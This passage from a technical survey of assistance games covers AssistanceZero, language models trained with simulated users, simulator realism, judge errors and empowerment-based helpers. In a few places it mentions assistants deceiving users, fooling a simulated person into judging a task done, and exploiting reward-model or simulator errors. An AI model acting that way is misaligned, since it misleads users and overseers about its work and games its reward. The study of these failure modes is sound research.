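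The PPO results suggest that formulating the task as an assistance game isn't enough by itself. The PPO assistants also trained with a simulated person and rewards computed from the true plan, but the best of them built only 7% of the house. That is closer to the fine-tuned assistant's 3% than to AssistanceZero's 27%, although the tests used different human models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from AssistanceZero's prediction and search.

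### A goal that the training program knows

The training program used the true plan both to compute the reward and to teach the goal head, while the fine-tuned assistant learned only from an expert who couldn't see the plan. Developers usually have no record of a real user's plan. A finished house shows roughly what its builder wanted, unless the builder put up with some of the assistant's mistakes, but many other tasks leave much less evidence of the user's goal.

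The goals were also all houses. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person wants something unlike anything in training, such as a bridge. The assistant may then become confident in a wrong goal, like the robot that had no mixed pies on its list.

MBAG avoids several other problems. The player knows exactly what to build, can see the assistant's work and can undo a wrong block by breaking it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive, but MBAG can't test this because so little is hidden from the player. The assistant also can't ask questions in words. And with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for 8% as much as an immediate one, so the assistant has little incentive to gather information that will be useful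 much later.

The experiment answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems. A neural network with search learned to help in a game with far too many goals to list, and it also helped when it played with real people.

### Follow-ups

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication by late 2026. Gensyn, which builds a network for decentralised machine learning, describes a Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero setup in *Introducing BlockAssist*. The assistant retrained on a recording of each session with its user. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* extends the idea to short programming problems. A fixed language model writes the suggestions, and a smaller model learns when and how to help from the lines the user keeps or deletes. Neither announcement gives performance figures, and Gensyn has since discontinued both projects, according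 to its pages *BlockAssist (Paused)* and *CodeAssist (Paused)*.

A related experiment supports Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation of why PPO failed. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach for people learning to fly racing drones. The learner wants a fast lap now, while the coach's reward depends on how well the learner will fly without help, so this isn't an assistance game. But like the assistant in an assistance game, the coach has to act without knowing something about the person, in this case their skill level. In simulation, the researchers gave the coach's network the true skill level and trained it with PPO. With real learners, the network receives a separate estimate instead.

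PPO therefore had to learn only how to act. In a study with 33 people, the coach reduced lap times by an average of 27.9% after 40 minutes of practice, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The hidden quantity, one of a short list of skill levels, was also much simpler than a house. A policy that is always given the skill level in training gains nothing by learning how to find it out, so this shortcut would work less well for an assistant that needs to ask questions.

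Other recent tests of assistance remain small. In one from *MindZero* (2026), a helper in a grid world watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to work out the goal early enough to be useful, but it can lose a lot of time if it commits to the wrong one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes that AssistanceZero performs well in experiments but has no proof of optimal play. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying assistance games to language models next, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task.

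## Language models trained with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating a conversation with a chatbot as an assistance game and training language models on such games instead of using RLHF. Other groups have run experiments close to this, mostly with assistants of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

### The proposal, part by part

Before each training conversation, the program draws a written task description from a large collection and gives it to a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. The assistant sees only the messages. When the simulated user ends the conversation, another language model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

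| Part of the game | In the proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State | the messages so far | anything that happens outside the conversation |
| Actions | one message at a time from each player | – |
| Reward parameters θ | a written task description | wishes that the description leaves out |
| Prior | a collection of descriptions | tasks unlike those in the collection |
| Human model | a prompted language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats | a person who adapts to the assistant |
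| Reward | the judge's verdict | a way to check the verdict |
| Belief | whatever the assistant's network works out from the messages | an explicit probability for each goal |

Suppose a user asks for a speech without mentioning that it is for a funeral. The proposed game gives the reward at the end, so the assistant benefits from asking a question that leads to the right speech. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because the judge is given the task. An assistant that fools the simulated person into thinking it has succeeded still gets a low score. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the person, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the person wouldn't notice.

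The proposal has no counterpart to the Minecraft assistant's goal head, and it is unclear what one would look like when the goal can be any piece of text. As in Minecraft, the simulated person stays fixed during training, but real users learn what a chatbot is good at and change how they ask.

### Rewarding a message for what follows it

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each response by the conversations it leads to. A simulator that knows the user's goal continues the conversation several times, and the reward for the response is the average score of these continuations. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a rating of how engaging the conversation was. A clarifying question can therefore earn a high reward if the conversations after it go better, even though it achieves nothing by itself. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with a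 model's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with simulated users in environments including travel planning and puzzles, and compared different ways of rewarding success. Their study with real people had only five participants and used a simplified protocol that was vulnerable to data leakage, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026).

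### When to ask

An assistant that always asks is as annoying as one that never does. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on asking. Their assistant can answer directly, cover several interpretations in one answer, or ask a question first. Its reward for a conversation is

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,(\text{number of questions})-\beta\,(\text{words in the final answer})$$

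with accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. The assistant sees α and β in its prompt. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. Covering a second interpretation in 20 extra words loses 2 points when β is 0.1 and 100 points when β is 5.

The training procedure has to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. In Alice's kitchen, a robot that guesses apple gets a reward of 10 half the time, which is more than the 9 it would get by asking. Training on the highest-scoring conversations would therefore teach it to guess. Berant and colleagues instead average the reward of each sequence of actions over all the interpretations of a question, so guessing apple gets an average of 5 and asking gets 9. They fine-tune the assistant on the best conversations that follow the sequence with the highest average, then repeat the process twice with the updated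 assistant.

Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, served as both assistant and simulated user. On trivia questions with several possible meanings, the trained assistant asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty, α, was 2, and 18% when it was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that was only prompted, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, going from 34% to 22%.

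On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant's average reward was 54, compared with 45 for an untrained one that always asked a clarifying question and 42 for one that always answered directly. Choosing the best sequence of actions in hindsight would have given about 65. Although the method is called self-play, only the assistant learns. The assistant may ask only one clarifying question, which the simulated user always answers.

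### What to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues hid information from an assistant so that they could measure how much of it the assistant recovered. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid up to 15 details from each description, and had a language model write a natural request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes a prompt for an image generator. The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details that a judge finds in that prompt.

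This reward measures the value of asking in the same way as the kitchen calculations. Let $v_t$ be the best expected result after $t$ answers. The value of question $t$ is $v_t-v_{t-1}$, and over $q$ questions these values add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{q}(v_t-v_{t-1})=v_q-v_0$$

Since $v_0$ doesn't depend on what the assistant asks, rewarding the final result also rewards good questions, provided the assistant uses the answers well.

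Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered 78% of the hidden details after training and 28% before, when it could ask one question per detail. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Training with simulated users who might run out of patience didn't help, even when the test users were impatient too. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

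In the test with people, 76 participants each tried to reproduce six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering whenever they liked.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the text's similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
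| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The questioning policy, learned entirely from simulated users, also worked with real ones. Participants answered fewer but longer questions and got closer to the target. The similarity scores compare numerical representations of texts and images, with identical items scoring 1. They don't measure whether anyone liked the result better. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, as the standard assistance game assumes. Both assistants asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study tested which questions they asked but not whether they could judge when a question was needed.

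### The distance between simulated and real users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models imitate users. The study had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without comment, whereas a person might complain.

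Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users match people on an index from 0 to 100, which combines six measures of behaviour, ratings and task success. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. In a small trial, telling a simulator about the differences made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were playing assigned roles, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulators.

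### What the assistant learns from an unrealistic user

An unrealistic simulator could still be good enough for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same 3-billion-parameter assistant several times and changing only the simulator. Their design is very close to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. The simulator knows the user's intent, the assistant sees only the conversation, and two language models that know the intent score the result.

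Three of the simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user. The simplest invented the whole conversation, another started from real users' opening messages, and the third was also given varied personalities, such as that of an impatient user. The last simulator was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and 283 people then used some of the assistants for writing tasks.

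| Simulator used in training | Judges' score with that simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 88.5 | 55% | 51% |
| Role-play, real opening messages | 86.8 | 60% | not tested |
| Role-play, real openings and varied personalities | 83.8 | 61% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 82.5 | 68% | 58% |

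The scores in the second column are in the reverse order of the results on real requests. They aren't strictly comparable, because a cooperative user makes any assistant look good, and developers shouldn't rely on them for the same reason. With the simplest simulator, training raised the judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5, yet real users had no clear preference between the trained assistant and the untrained one. The judges and their instructions were the same in every run, so the differences between the trained assistants come from the simulator.

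CollabLLM helped real writers, but the assistant from Suh and colleagues did not, even though they reused CollabLLM's role-playing prompt. This may be because Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM specifically for tasks such as document writing.

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced significantly better assistants, with the win rate on WildBench rising from 68% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator to 75% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Larger role-playing models did not produce a significant improvement, possibly because they only write more fluently, whereas a larger model fitted to real messages predicts those messages better.

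Fine-tuning on real conversations doesn't always fix the problem, however. UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat, scored only 62 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle in τ-bench too, because it learned from open-ended chats rather than tasks with long lists of rules and tools. The human data has to come from a setting similar to the one where the assistant will work.

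A simulator can also become less accurate during training. It has learned from people's replies to existing chatbots, and as the assistant changes, conversations move into situations that this data doesn't cover. The assistant may then exploit unrealistic replies, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model's errors outside its training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from a real conversation and continuing it for only a few turns, but an assistant that never sees the later turns may not learn to ask questions whose benefits appear only then. They also suggest collecting new conversations with the updated assistant and refitting the simulator. This is like collecting new rounds of comparisons in RLHF, and it brings back the human labour that simulation was meant to save.

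### Users who leave things out

If real users are less forthcoming than simulated ones, developers could make the simulated ones less forthcoming too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, did this by replacing sentences in a simulated user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user isn't told what was removed. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, working on shopping and booking tasks.

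The table shows the success rates of the larger agent when it trained with GRPO.

| Task and training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, trained with complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Shopping, trained with 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| Booking, trained with complete replies | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Booking, trained with 40% missing | 85.9% | 74.8% |

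Training with the right kind of user made no reliable difference. A prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after receiving one, but hardly changed its success. The agent was bad at recognising what it lacked. When it wrote down which details were missing, it included about half of those it had already received.

Bao and colleagues suspected that the learning signal was too coarse. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for the missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. In their alternative, STAGPO, the agent writes a short note before each action about what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to get it. The algorithm then compares turns from different conversations about the same task when their notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns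 that led to better results.

With 40% of sentences missing, this raised the larger agent's success rate on booking tasks from 74.8% to 81.5%, and the smaller agent's from 72.0% to 76.8%. The larger agent gained less on shopping tasks, where its lead over the best alternative was within the noise. UserRL's method reached only 57.9% with the smaller agent on booking tasks, but this isn't a fair test of the original method, which starts with about 5,000 conversations generated with GPT-4o, whereas here it started with 33 of the agent's own conversations.

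Setting up the right game wasn't enough without an algorithm that could learn from it, as in Minecraft, where PPO learned to do almost nothing. The simulated users are still artificial because they leave a marker where a detail such as a date is missing, which a real person who forgot to mention it wouldn't do.

### Errors in the judge

In this kind of training, a language model usually supplies the reward as well, so the reward errors of RLHF are added to the errors in the human model. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench so that biases in the training judges would not inflate the results. Knowing θ protects the judge against only some tricks. For example, a task description may show that the user wanted a summary of the evidence on a drug, but it doesn't show whether the studies in the summary exist.

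Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the conversations that people had taken part in and then rated. On scales with three to five options, its ratings were higher than people's by 1.1 points for how human-like the agent was and by 0.8 points for willingness to use the agent again. It judged whether the agent had completed the task slightly more strictly than people did.

Users can also disagree with the results when a program replaces the judge. τ-bench uses a program to check whether the agent has left the database in the right state. Users thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. Some users may also have misjudged whether the agent succeeded, since they couldn't see the database.

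In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) use one model as both the simulated user and the judge. Before each reply, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last message, including a rating from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on WildChat conversations to which Gemini 3.1 Pro had added assessments inferred from the users' messages. Assistants trained on the simulator's ratings matched those trained with separate judges, while using less than half the computation.

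The ratings are only roughly accurate. On conversations held back from training, the largest simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those Gemini had inferred, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was prompted but not fine-tuned. Combining the two roles also gives up a protection in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. Naous and colleagues restrict the simulator's assessment to things a user could notice. This makes the simulator more like a real user, but an assistant trained on its ratings is rewarded more for work that looks good, as in ordinary RLHF with raters who see only part of the work.

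### Can a learned program reason under uncertainty?

Shah's more basic objection is that assistance games fit systems that plan explicitly, using a belief and a search that developers have programmed. In scaled-up deep learning, developers choose a training objective, and training produces a program that nobody wrote. Any reasoning about what the user might want has to happen inside that program, and calling the training problem an assistance game doesn't make it happen.

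The best reply is that training can reward the behaviour that an accurate belief about the user's goal would produce. An assistant that can't tell what it is missing will ask useless questions and get less reward, so training favours any internal process that keeps track of the goal. The image experiment supports this, since the assistant learned to ask questions that drew useful answers from real people, although nobody had programmed a belief into it.

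The reply shows that the incentive exists, but training may not produce the reasoning. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the agents had an incentive to notice missing information but barely improved. Even the written notes in STAGPO didn't work as a belief, and were useful mainly for sorting turns into comparable groups. Rewarding the agent for accurate notes had not helped in earlier experiments. When the smaller agent wrote the same notes but trained with ordinary GRPO, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 77% with STAGPO.

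An assistant could also learn which questions usually help in its training tasks without representing its own uncertainty. It might ask about colours and positions because developers hid those details in training, then fail to ask anything in a new kind of task where other details matter. This matters for the off-switch argument, which depends on the assistant actually being uncertain about the goal. Larger models may generalise better than the small ones in these experiments, but nobody can tell that from the questions they ask on familiar tasks.

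### Helping without inferring a goal

Another approach avoids inferring rewards altogether. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much the person's actions can influence what happens later. One way to write it is as the mutual information between the person's action $A^H$ and a future state $S^+$:

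$$\mathcal E(s)=I\big(A^H;\,S^+\mid s\big)$$

Suppose Alice can reach apples, blueberries and cherries, is equally likely to pick each, and each leads to a different pie. Her choice then carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information about the result. If the robot has already filled the pie with apples, her choice makes no difference and carries zero bits. A robot that maximises this information would clear the worktop and set out all three fruits, without needing to know which one she wants.

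Myers and colleagues estimate this quantity with a neural network. In tests with simulated people, their method did better than earlier empowerment methods in small grid worlds and also worked in the cooking game Overcooked.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Text that a language model can easily predict probably involves no real decision, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a choice to make. The method needs only existing code, and trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose combined estimated probability stays above a threshold. If each token has a probability of 95% and the threshold is 50%, the suggestion is 13 tokens long.

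In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With simulated programmers, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant fine-tuned on demonstrations.

Empowerment measures how many results a person can bring about, regardless of their value. If Alice could also choose among ten ways of burning the pie, her empowerment would rise to 3.7 bits. A robot maximising her empowerment would hold back even if it were 95% sure she wanted apple, although starting the pie would probably save her time. Giving one person more control can also leave less for someone else who shares the kitchen. In programming, the assistant may write a common bug because it is easy to predict, and may stop at the hard part, where the programmer most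 wants help. The method still depends on a model of the human, since a language model has to estimate what the programmer would have written without help.
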